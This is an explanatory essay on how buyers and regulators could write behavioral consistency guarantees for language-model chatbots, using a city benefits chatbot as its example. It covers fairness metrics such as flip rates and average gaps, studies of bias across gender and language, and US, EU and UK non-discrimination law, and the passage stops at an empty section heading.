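# Behavioral consistency guarantees in AI procurement and regulation

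## What a consistency guarantee would promise

A behavioral consistency guarantee is a documented commitment that a named feature of an AI system's behavior will not change by more than a stated limit when a named feature of the request changes. For example, a supplier might promise that its chatbot's answers about a housing grant will be as complete in Spanish as in English, or that a man and a woman with the same income will get the same answer. A buyer could write such a promise into a contract, and a regulator could demand it from everyone who sells or runs a certain kind of system.

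A consistency guarantee matters most for systems built on language models, because nobody can check them the way an official checks an ordinary online form. The form applies a written rule, such as an income limit, but a language model has no such rule to inspect, and its answer can change with details irrelevant to the case. ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, put citizens' questions about public services to 11 models and found the models inconsistent and hard to rely on, although it expects them to improve.

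### Models, prompts and versions

A large language model is a program, trained on vast and varied data, that writes replies in ordinary language. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), gives US federal agencies roughly this definition to use when they buy one, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The text that the model receives, called the prompt, includes the user's question and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every question, such as "answer only from the city's own web pages" or "do not give legal advice". The organization that runs the service usually supplies the system prompt. Many services also look up relevant passages in a set of documents and add them to the prompt, so that the model can use the current rules. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a British government tool, takes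 a question in plain English, adds context and the system prompt, and calls on a model that runs on Amazon's servers.

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This complicates any promise that a model will behave consistently.

A model version is one fixed state of a model, which the developer identifies by a name or a date. The official record for DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, lists the version claude-sonnet-4-20250514, whose last eight digits give a date in May 2025. Developers eventually retire versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives June 15, 2026 as the day the company retired this one from its own service, though Amazon, which hosts the model for the British government, may keep a different timetable. By then, GOV.UK Chat had already moved from OpenAI's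 technology to Anthropic's Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). A promise about GOV.UK Chat would therefore have to hold through a change of model, unlike a promise about one dated version of Claude.

### Who stands between the developer and the resident

The developer trains the model and usually controls how customers reach it. The deployer uses the system on its own customers, staff, applicants or citizens. For GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic is the developer, Amazon hosts the model, and the Government Digital Service is the deployer. The deployer does a large share of the work. DSIT says the service draws on roughly 100,000 pages of official guidance, retrieves the passages that fit a question, and runs a further model check on each draft answer before the user sees it.

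Other supply chains involve more companies. An outside vendor supplies the platform for DBT's *AI chatbot*, which serves businesses on a British government website. The department can set instructions on the platform and choose among models from several developers, and at release it had chosen OpenAI's GPT-5. American agencies often buy through resellers or through firms that build a model into a larger product, and Vought warns them that sources closer to the original developer can generally provide more information. New York City's technology office contracted with about 50 vendors for its MyCity portal, which included a chatbot, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

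An inconsistent answer can start at any link in the chain. The model may treat two users differently. The system prompt may lack instructions for Spanish. The city may never have translated an English page, or a filter may block an unusual phrasing. Whoever signs the contract may control only one of these links and will hesitate to guarantee the rest.

The affected person and the regulator are also involved, but neither signs the contract. The affected person receives the system's answer and bears the loss if it is wrong, usually without knowing what the system told anyone else. The regulator enforces public law, including anti-discrimination law, and can act against a developer or a deployer regardless of their contract.

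### A city buys a benefits chatbot

The example used throughout is a city that buys a chatbot to tell residents which benefits they can claim. A resident describes her household, income and rent, and the chatbot replies that she probably qualifies for one program and not for another, and explains how to apply. One company trained the model, a reseller adapted it and signed the contract, and the city's welfare department wrote the standing instructions. The chatbot does not decide claims, but a resident who is told she does not qualify may never apply, and the city will have no record of a refusal.

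Governments already use chatbots to answer questions about public services. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that benefits, tax, and driving and transport were the three subjects in most demand when GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes efforts that summer to connect city chatbots to digital maps. New York's chatbot opened in 2023 to advise businesses and later took questions about city services generally. Reporters found it giving answers that would have led employers to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of workers' tips. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026.

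### Groups, languages and contexts

A guarantee has to specify what may change in a request without changing the answer. The candidates are who is asking, the language they use, and the context. Context covers the wording of the question, the conversation before it, and how it reaches the model, such as through a phone app or a website.

Benefits advice provides an example of the first kind of failure. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations between chatbots and people whose gender, ethnicity and age they knew, and added a question about eligibility for a US government benefit to the end of each. The question included every fact needed to decide eligibility, which did not depend on gender. Yet two openly available models, Llama3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified.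 Any signal of gender came from the earlier conversation, in which some users may have stated their gender outright. These models are older than those a city would buy today, and the test allowed only yes-or-no answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current chatbot. The finding still matters to the city because it shows that a chatbot can respond to a user's gender without ever asking about it.

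The clearest recent case for languages concerns voting. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on 15 practical questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. The researchers judged 71 percent of the English answers accurate and complete, against 55 percent of the Spanish ones. Most of the shortfall came from Spanish answers that had the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted document. The benefits chatbot could fail in the same way, by telling a Spanish speaker about a grant but not its closing date. The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once in each language, so the score of any single product is rough, but all six did worse in Spanish.

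New York's auditors found, almost by accident, that rewording a question seemed to change how well the city's chatbot answered it. They asked about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the end to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed reply. But the New York City Comptroller also reports that the chatbot declined a question about restaurant trash, then answered it in full when the auditors repeated it. Some of the apparent effect of word order may have been chance, and only repeated runs of both wordings could separate the two. How testers access a model raises a similar doubt about most published tests. De la Fuente and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces for five of their six models, and they caution that the consumer apps may use different system prompts and filters.

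The dimensions overlap in practice, so a promise about wording can also protect a group that the contract doesn't name. People who write "kid 5 year old" often learned English late, and the auditors pointed out that a chatbot that is sensitive to syntax may disproportionately harm them and people with learning disabilities.

Some differences are appropriate. A mother of three should hear about programs that a single man cannot claim. The first task in drafting a guarantee is deciding which differences to permit, which the next section covers.

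### Four strengths of commitment

Suppose the city worries about its Spanish-speaking residents and asks the reseller for a promise. The reseller could offer anything from a sheet of test results to a warranty, and that choice would heavily affect what the city could do about a bad chatbot.

The weakest commitment is to disclose test results. The reseller hands over its English and Spanish scores and promises that it has reported them fully and honestly. The Government Digital Service made a comparable disclosure to the public in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It reported that accuracy had risen from 76 to 90 percent, and explained that experts and automated tools had scored the answers against the standards for published guidance. Such a figure is useful to a buyer, though perhaps it leaves out what the buyer most needs to know. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026)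 put common tax questions to the same service, and the results suggested lower accuracy. One answer wrongly ruled out capital gains tax on a house given to a sister. The sample was small, and both findings can be true because 90 percent is an average over all topics. An average over all residents could also hide a gap between languages.

If the reseller withholds or falsifies its results, the city can insist on the real ones. It can also stop paying or end the contract, provided the contract makes disclosure important enough. Vought tells federal agencies to label their documentation requirements as material to payment, so that an agency can terminate when a vendor refuses to correct a failure. Bad results that the reseller discloses honestly give the city no claim, but they are useful earlier, while the city can still choose another supplier.

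A firmer promise is to follow an agreed test procedure. The parties settle in advance which questions to ask, in which languages and how many times, who scores the answers, and when to repeat the test, for instance after every change of model version. Without an agreed procedure, New York City's technology office and the New York City Comptroller reached different accuracy rates for the city's chatbot. The office maintained that it was more than 95 percent accurate, while the Comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. The office had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded, and the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked. The office had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement". If the contract set the procedure, a supplier would be in breach if it skipped the Spanish questions or changed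 the scoring, but not if it scored poorly. In the event of a breach, the city could demand a proper test and refuse to accept a new version until it had one.

The third kind of commitment is a numerical limit on a named test. The reseller might promise that the share of complete answers in Spanish will fall no more than a stated number of points below the share in English. If the test shows a wider gap, the city can reject the system, withhold payment until the reseller repairs it, or terminate the contract, without having to show that any resident lost money. City governments already set such limits for more routine qualities. New York's policy on public websites requires an average page response time of under three seconds, but in the city's own scans the chatbot feature took more than 24 seconds to load. The technology office replied that these were complex transactions, for which it set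 the limit at 30 seconds, and the auditors answered that opening a chat window is a simple one. A numerical limit can settle a dispute only if the contract also specifies what the limit applies to.

The strongest commitment is a warranty of behavior in actual use. The reseller promises that the chatbot will treat Spanish-speaking and English-speaking residents alike when they come with their own questions. If it doesn't, the city could require a repair and claim its losses, even if the system had passed every test in the contract. Those losses might include the cost of finding the residents whom the chatbot had misled. The city would first have to prove the failure, which is hard because residents who speak different languages also differ in other ways, such as income and number of children. Records help, and GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for 12 months, according to DSIT. But it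 also tells people not to share personal information and rejects questions that contain an email address or a phone number. This protects privacy but leaves a deployer with little idea of which groups its users belong to.

A regulator can choose among the same four strengths of commitment, with orders and fines in place of contract remedies. Both buyers and regulators have to work out which strength is feasible for user groups, for languages and for contexts. A commitment is feasible if a supplier could honestly promise it and a city could enforce it. There is no reason to expect the same strength to be feasible for all three dimensions.

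## Choosing what must stay the same and what may differ

A city cannot test a promise to "treat residents alike" until the contract says which residents, on which questions, and what counts as alike. A specification that a tester can use has four parts:

- The altered feature is what changes between two versions of the same request, such as the resident's first name.
- The set of cases is the collection of requests in which the tester makes that change.
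- The measured behavior is what the tester records from each answer.
- The allowed difference is how far the two sets of records may diverge before the supplier is in breach.

The altered feature has to be something a tester can edit, so a test involving gender has to change a cue to it, such as a name or the words "single father". In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) varied only the names on invented job, loan and medical files. They point out that a name also hints at social class and may be unfamiliar, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to the group, the class or the unfamiliarity. A contract should therefore specify the cue as well as the group.

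The choice of test cases matters because most requests are easy. A family with no income will probably hear that it qualifies for food assistance whatever its surname, so a supplier could pass by testing hundreds of such families. A better set includes many borderline cases, such as families with incomes just under the legal limit, where a detail like the surname could more easily change the answer.

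A yes-or-no answer can also hide a difference in treatment. Morla and colleagues record the interest-rate tier as well as the approval in their lending test, since an approved applicant can still pay more. They also record whether a model asks for further information before it decides. For example, the benefits chatbot could tell a man and a woman that they both qualify but ask only the woman for extra proof of income.

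### Average gaps and flip rates

The allowed difference needs a formula. Suppose a tester runs N cases in two versions, a and b. Let yᵢ(a) be 1 if the chatbot says that the resident in case i probably qualifies when the request carries version a, and 0 if it doesn't. Two common measures are:

average gap = (1/N) × Σ [yᵢ(a) − yᵢ(b)]

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ |yᵢ(a) − yᵢ(b)|

The average gap is the difference between the shares of favorable answers in the two versions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. The formulas differ only in that the flip rate uses the absolute value of each change, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

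Suppose a tester changes the name in each of 1,000 cases from a man's to a woman's, and 100 answers go from yes to no, 100 go from no to yes, and 800 stay the same. The average gap is zero, but the flip rate is 20 percent. Two hundred residents would have received a different answer under another name, yet the chatbot would still satisfy a contract that limits only the average gap.

Real models can also have a high flip rate and a small average gap. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) turned census records into short descriptions, changed only the person's sex, and asked an openly available model whether the person earned more than $50,000. Out of 4,999 pairs, the model answered yes only for the man in 348 and only for the woman in 319, which is a flip rate of 13.3 percent and an average gap of 0.6 points. They also ran three models on three tasks, with and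 without written-out reasoning. Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine combinations, but it widened the average gap in four, narrowed it in four and left it unchanged in one. A city that switched to a reasoning model could therefore see its chatbot's flip rate rise while the average gap narrowed.

The city needs to limit both the flip rate and the average gap. The flip rate is never smaller than the size of the average gap, so a limit on flips also limits the gap. But some flips have nothing to do with gender, and any model that answers with some randomness has a noise floor, the share of decisions that change when the identical request runs again. Scattered flips in both directions make the service unreliable, while a steady tilt against women is more serious and can be small enough to go unnoticed among the random flips.

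It should also calculate the average gap separately for each benefit. In the example above, all 100 losses for women might concern the housing grant and all 100 losses for men a childcare subsidy. The overall gap would still be zero, even though the chatbot favored men on the grant and women on the subsidy. Summary figures can also hide large effects on individuals. In a credit-scoring example from *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023), two models' predictions typically changed very little with an applicant's gender and ethnicity, but changed a great deal for some applicants.

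### Who counts as similar

A paired test compares two invented residents who are identical except for one cue. Real residents differ in many ways, so a promise about actual service needs a definition of which residents count as similar. Computer scientists have proposed two well-known definitions of fairness between individuals, but deciding who is similar is difficult under both.

The first is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires that similar people get similar outcomes. The definition assumes a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is close to 0 if they are alike for the task in hand and close to 1 if they are very different. If M(x) is the set of probabilities with which a system gives person x each possible outcome, the system is fair when, for every pair of people,

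D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only answers are yes and no, D is just the difference in the chance of a yes. If two residents are 0.05 apart and one has an 80 percent chance of hearing that she qualifies, the other's chance must lie between 75 and 85 percent.

The result depends on how the distance between two people, meaning how different they are for the task, is measured. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public. Even a simple formula involves debatable choices. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example that divides the difference between two people's years of experience by the largest difference in the dataset,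 so adding one applicant with 40 years' experience could make all the others look more alike.

Sharp cutoffs in benefits law create another problem. A resident who earns a dollar less than the income limit and one who earns a dollar more are nearly the same by any ordinary standard, but the correct answers for them are opposite. The distance measure would have to place them far apart, so whoever writes it must build in the eligibility rules.

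Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with herself instead. A decision is fair if it would have been the same in a world where she belonged to a different group. In their notation, A is the protected characteristic, X is what else the system knows about her, U is the unobserved background and Ŷ is the decision:

P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

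The arrow means setting A to a given value and letting everything that A influences change with it. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but its prices are unfair because the same driver, had she been of another race, might have chosen a car of another color and paid less to insure it.

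Applying this definition requires a causal model of what would have been different, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a woman who earns $19,000 would have earned $24,000 as a man, a benefit with an income limit of $20,000 fails the test, because she would have got a different answer as a man. Yet the city still has to apply the limit. They mention variants of the definition that permit some causal routes, which could include the one through income.

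A paired test avoids the question by changing the cue while keeping income, rent and household the same. Morla and colleagues state that swapping names this way is weaker than counterfactual fairness. The weaker version seems right for the benefits chatbot, because the city wants accurate advice under the existing rules and no supplier can promise to correct for unequal wages.

### The same decision for different reasons

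A model can make equal decisions for two groups but base them on different reasoning for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for this in credit decisions. They trained small neural networks on loan data and matched each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who had similar finances and the same credit label, good or bad. They then calculated how much each input, such as the size of the loan, contributed to each decision.

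Popoola and Sheppard tested five established methods for making outcomes fairer between men and women on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Under three of the methods, about 90 percent of applicants got the same decision as their match through a different pattern of contributions. Under the other two, the share was about 70 percent, close to the 68 percent for a network trained without a fairness method. They conclude that the first three methods turned visible differences into hidden ones.

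The 90 percent figure may overstate the bias. The matched applicants were different people with similar but not identical finances, so the patterns would differ somewhat even in a fair model. A different way of calculating contributions could also give a different result. These networks are also far simpler than a language model.

The concern also applies to chatbots. A chatbot might tell a man that he doesn't qualify because of his own income, and tell a woman in the same position that she doesn't because of her partner's. The decision is the same, but one of them will try to correct the wrong thing. Since residents act on the stated reasons, the practical remedy is to record which rule and which facts each answer cites. A supplier can promise that the cited rules and facts will be consistent without promising anything about the model's internal workings.

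### Differences to permit

A promise of consistent behavior without exceptions would forbid some good advice. Each exception should specify the fact or request that triggers it and what must still stay the same. An exception for "women" or "young people" is too broad, as the following cases show.

Some programs depend on medical facts that differ by sex. A pregnant resident should hear about prenatal care, and a free cancer screening may be relevant only to people with a particular organ. The chatbot should decide which programs to mention based on the pregnancy or the medical need. If it used gender instead, it could mention maternity programs to every woman and omit them when a man asks on behalf of his pregnant wife.

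Protecting minors is harder, because users often don't state their age. If a user says she is 15, the chatbot may ask for less personal information and suggest youth services, but it should still give her the address of an emergency shelter. A chatbot that guesses age from spelling and slang will sometimes treat adults as children, including some who learned English late. The city can limit the different treatment to users who state an age. This rule will miss some minors, which seems acceptable for benefits advice but might not be for a service that discusses drugs or sex.

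Disability can be a condition of eligibility, in which case the answer itself must change. It can also call for an accommodation, such as a written description instead of a map for a blind resident, or a telephone appointment for someone who cannot travel. The law may require such adjustments, as the next section explains. They should change how a resident gets help without reducing the help, so a wheelchair user should hear about the same job-training programs as anyone else.

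Benefits also vary with local law, so residents of different states should often get different answers. Within a city, however, a neighborhood can be a proxy for race. Dwork and colleagues list redlining, the practice of restricting services in such neighborhoods, among the evils that fairness should prevent. The exception for location should therefore cover only boundaries where the rules change.

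A resident may also ask for plainer wording. The chatbot can then use shorter sentences and drop technical terms, but it must keep the conclusion, the deadline and the list of documents. A tester can check for each of these. Grammatical mistakes in a resident's question are not a request for a simpler answer. The chatbot may offer one, but it shouldn't switch without saying so.

### Testing whether a model draws the right distinctions

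Many bias tests cannot detect when a model wrongly ignores differences between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that groups should be treated identically. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One of these asks which item a shop that bans headwear at work might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

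Wang and colleagues use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated the same)

Difference awareness measures whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and contextual awareness measures whether it does so only when it should. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness, while one that always does may score well on it but will score badly on contextual awareness. In late 2024, two models that scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests rarely got above 0.75 on either measure. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say neither sex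 was when told to be fair.

The problem persists in newer models. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on some of the same questions. It also tests a two-step method in which the model decides whether group membership is relevant before answering. The table gives GPT-5.6-Luna's results on questions about whether to make special efforts to recruit Black or white Americans into particular occupations. The last column is derived from the model's overall accuracy.

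| Instruction to the model | Correct when a distinction is called for | Correct when equal treatment is called for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 44% |
| Review the answer for bias (average of three prompts) | 25% | 91% |
| Decide first whether the group matters | 90% | 14% |

Both instructions mostly traded one kind of error for the other. The percentages themselves depend on a contested view of affirmative action. Wang and colleagues call these questions normative because the right answer depends on values, and distinguish them from descriptive questions, which have a factual answer. Whether a pregnant resident qualifies for a program is a descriptive question that the city can answer from the eligibility rules.

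A supplier might improve its flip rate by adding "treat everyone the same" to the system prompt, but this could also stop the chatbot from mentioning programs that only some residents can claim. The city's test set should therefore include both cases where the answer must change and cases where it must stay the same.

### Equal but bad service

A chatbot that answers every question with "please call the office" has an average gap of zero and a flip rate of zero. The formal definitions of fairness do not rule it out. Dwork and colleagues note that a system can always meet their condition by giving everyone the same probabilities. Kusner and colleagues note that their definition does not address how good the predictions are. Both pair the fairness condition with a separate goal of making useful decisions.

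A contract that leaves out this second goal gives the supplier an easy way to comply. For example, the supplier could close the gap that de la Fuente and colleagues found between English and Spanish voting advice by making the English answers worse.

Popoola and Sheppard trained a network on the German data to predict well and reason consistently, and the gap in error rates between men and women fell to zero. This may have happened because the network approved everyone, which treats men and women identically but is of no use to a lender. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.8235, exactly the score a lender would get by approving everyone in this dataset, where 70 percent of borrowers are good risks. Popoola and Sheppard suggest instead that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes.

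A consistency term needs a minimum quality standard that the system must meet for each group, not just on average. Evasive answers should count as failures unless the case needs a human.

Separate limits for quality and consistency are safer than one number that combines them. *Instability Floors* (2026), which concerns AI systems that make clinical decisions, defines a flip rate that counts only pairs in which both answers fall within a range that clinicians accept, although it reports no results for this measure. The measure helps separate sensitivity to identity from plain error. But it leaves out every pair in which one person got an acceptable answer and the other did not, and those pairs should worry the city most.

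### A specification for the benefits chatbot

The table below gives the four parts for gender, along with the permitted differences and the quality floor. The figures are illustrative. A later section explains how to choose the equivalence margin, which is the largest gap the parties agree to ignore, and how many cases are needed to support it.

| Part | Entry in the contract |
|---|---|
| Altered feature | The resident's gender, which the tester signals with a first name and the sentence "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Nothing else in the message changes. |
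| Set of cases | 1,000 household descriptions by the city's caseworkers, spread evenly over ten benefit programs. In half of them, a deciding fact such as income lies close to the legal limit. |
| Measured behavior | Whether the chatbot says that the resident probably qualifies; which rule and facts it cites; whether it gives the deadline, the documents and the way to apply; whether it asks for more information first. |
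| Allowed difference | For each program, an average gap of at most 2 percentage points in favorable answers, in either direction. Over all cases, a flip rate at most 3 points above the noise floor. The same limits apply to the other recorded items. |
| Permitted differences | The answer must change when pregnancy, age, disability or place of residence changes what the resident can claim, and 200 further cases check that it does. A request for plain language may change the wording but none of the required facts. |
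| Quality floor | Caseworkers judge at least 90 percent of answers correct and complete for men, and at least 90 percent for women. A referral to the office counts as a failure unless the caseworkers marked the case as needing one. |

To cover Spanish speakers, the city could replace the first row and keep most of the others. It would also need someone to check that the Spanish request means exactly the same as the English one, which is much harder than changing a name.

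## What non-discrimination law requires and forbids

The limits in the city's contract bind only the parties that sign it, and those parties must also follow non-discrimination law, whatever the contract contains. The law covers some harms that a paired test on gender would miss. It also requires some differences in treatment that a carelessly drafted consistency term would forbid.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

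Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a welfare office turns women away. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. For example, an office that accepts only a driver's license as proof of identity may cause disparate impact if one ethnic group is much less likely to drive.

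To win a disparate treatment case in the United States, the claimant must prove that the decision went against her because of a protected characteristic. Direct evidence is rare, so courts often use the Supreme Court's three-step test from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). A job applicant first shows that she belonged to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept seeking applicants. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, she must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

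In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described the search for a cause as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A paired test closely resembles this inquiry. A claimant can seldom rerun a manager's decision with only the applicant's sex changed, but a tester can rerun a chatbot's decision that way.

Disparate impact cases don't require proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognized them in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress amended Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, to cover them in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The Harvard Law Review's *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) explains how the burden of proof shifts between employee and employer. The employee first shows that a practice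 produces unequal results, such as far more men being hired than women. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the employee can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

This seems to suit AI, since a system's results are easier to observe than why it produced them. But *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* also reports that scholars worry the defense may be too easy to meet. A system built to predict a legitimate outcome, such as which applicants will stay in the job, can usually pass as necessary even if it relies on a proxy for race.

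Title VII covers only employment, so it wouldn't help a resident who uses the benefits chatbot. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds the city, but the Supreme Court reads it as effectively barring only intentional discrimination. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Court required proof that officials chose a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A city that unknowingly buys a chatbot biased against women probably lacks that intent. Whose intent would count is also unsettled, since the people who wrote the training data, the developer and the city all influence the chatbot's answers.

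Correcting unequal results can itself be disparate treatment. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), a city threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. A group of mostly white firefighters sued and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

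The benefits chatbot's supplier could face the same problem if it closed a gap between groups by using a different threshold for each. Preventing names from affecting the chatbot's answers is much less risky, because it removes a difference in treatment instead of adding one. For an American buyer, a promise of invariance is therefore legally safer than a promise of equal outcomes.

### What is in force in the United States

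President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025 sought to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority, review pending investigations and lawsuits, and repeal or amend Title VI disparate-impact regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). Title VI bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including many city benefits.

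An executive order cannot amend a statute. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that Title VII's text is unchanged and employees can still sue over disparate impact. But in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and on December 10, 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its Title VI regulations. Private individuals had depended on the government to enforce such provisions since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), which held that they could not sue to enforce them themselves. A resident who suspects that the chatbot disadvantages Black residents now has little prospect of success under federal law unless she can prove intentional discrimination.

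Credit law has changed in the same direction. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the act's implementing regulation and declared that the act does not recognize disparate impact. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that a lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic still commits disparate treatment, and that the rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law.

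According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous. This weakens the bureau's new position as much as it would have weakened the old one.

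State law now matters more, and it varies widely. The table shows the position in five states in December 2026.

| State | Main rule on AI and discrimination | Can unequal effects create liability without intent? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employment regulations on automated decision systems, since October 2025 | Yes, in employment and in programs that receive state money |
| Colorado | None yet; a new act starts on January 1, 2027 | The new act imposes no duty to prevent discrimination; older state law still applies |
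| Illinois | Amendment to the Human Rights Act on employers' use of AI, since January 1, 2026 | Yes, for employers; a 2003 act also covers state and local government |
| New Jersey | Civil rights rules on disparate impact, since December 2025 | Yes, in areas including jobs, housing, lending and public accommodations |
| Texas | AI act, since January 1, 2026 | Not under the AI act, which requires intent; yes under an older employment statute |

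Colorado had gone furthest, with a 2024 AI act that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new act drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), as well as mandatory impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It mostly sets transparency, documentation and consumer rights requirements for tools that "materially influence" important decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine warned at the time, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay even these requirements.

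In Connecticut, by contrast, employers cannot use AI as a defense to a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). State protections could still face a federal challenge. The National Association of Realtors reported that the 2025 order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact.

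A city's legal exposure depends heavily on its state. A resident of Chicago could sue over a chatbot whose methods have the effect of discriminating by race, national origin or gender, because the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 covers local government. A resident of Houston would have no comparable claim under the Texas AI act. An invariance term in the contract would protect both cities equally against their supplier, but it would not give either resident a right to sue.

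### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law calls disparate treatment direct discrimination. Its nearest concept to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage. An organization can defend indirect discrimination as objectively justified if it shows that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. This defense is generally not available for direct discrimination, with few exceptions, chiefly for age.

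The EU spreads its non-discrimination rules over several directives, which member states write into national law. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment, social protection, and goods and services, so it would apply to a benefits chatbot. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. Separate directives cover sex discrimination, including one on state social security and another on goods and services. Many countries' own laws go further, but a supplier that sells across the EU cannot assume that every characteristic has the same protection everywhere.

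Claimants also have a lighter burden of proof than in American disparate-treatment cases. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. A failed paired test could well be such a fact, especially when nobody can explain the system's answer.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 brings the protected characteristics into one statute that covers work, services and public functions. In Essop v. Home Office (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain the disparity. A person challenging an opaque model would be in much the same position.

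Good intentions are no defense to direct discrimination in the UK. Eastleigh's council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife swam free. In 1990 the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, whatever the council's motive, because he would have got in free but for his sex. The rule mentioned only pension age, but because pension age depended on sex, the court treated the rule as based on sex.

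British public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they exercise their functions. South Wales Police never checked for itself whether the facial recognition software it used was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer kept details of the training data confidential. In R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its duty, although no one had proved that the software was biased. A British council that bought the benefits chatbot would therefore have a legal reason to insist on tests, and a supplier's trade secrets would not excuse the council from its duty.

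### When language counts

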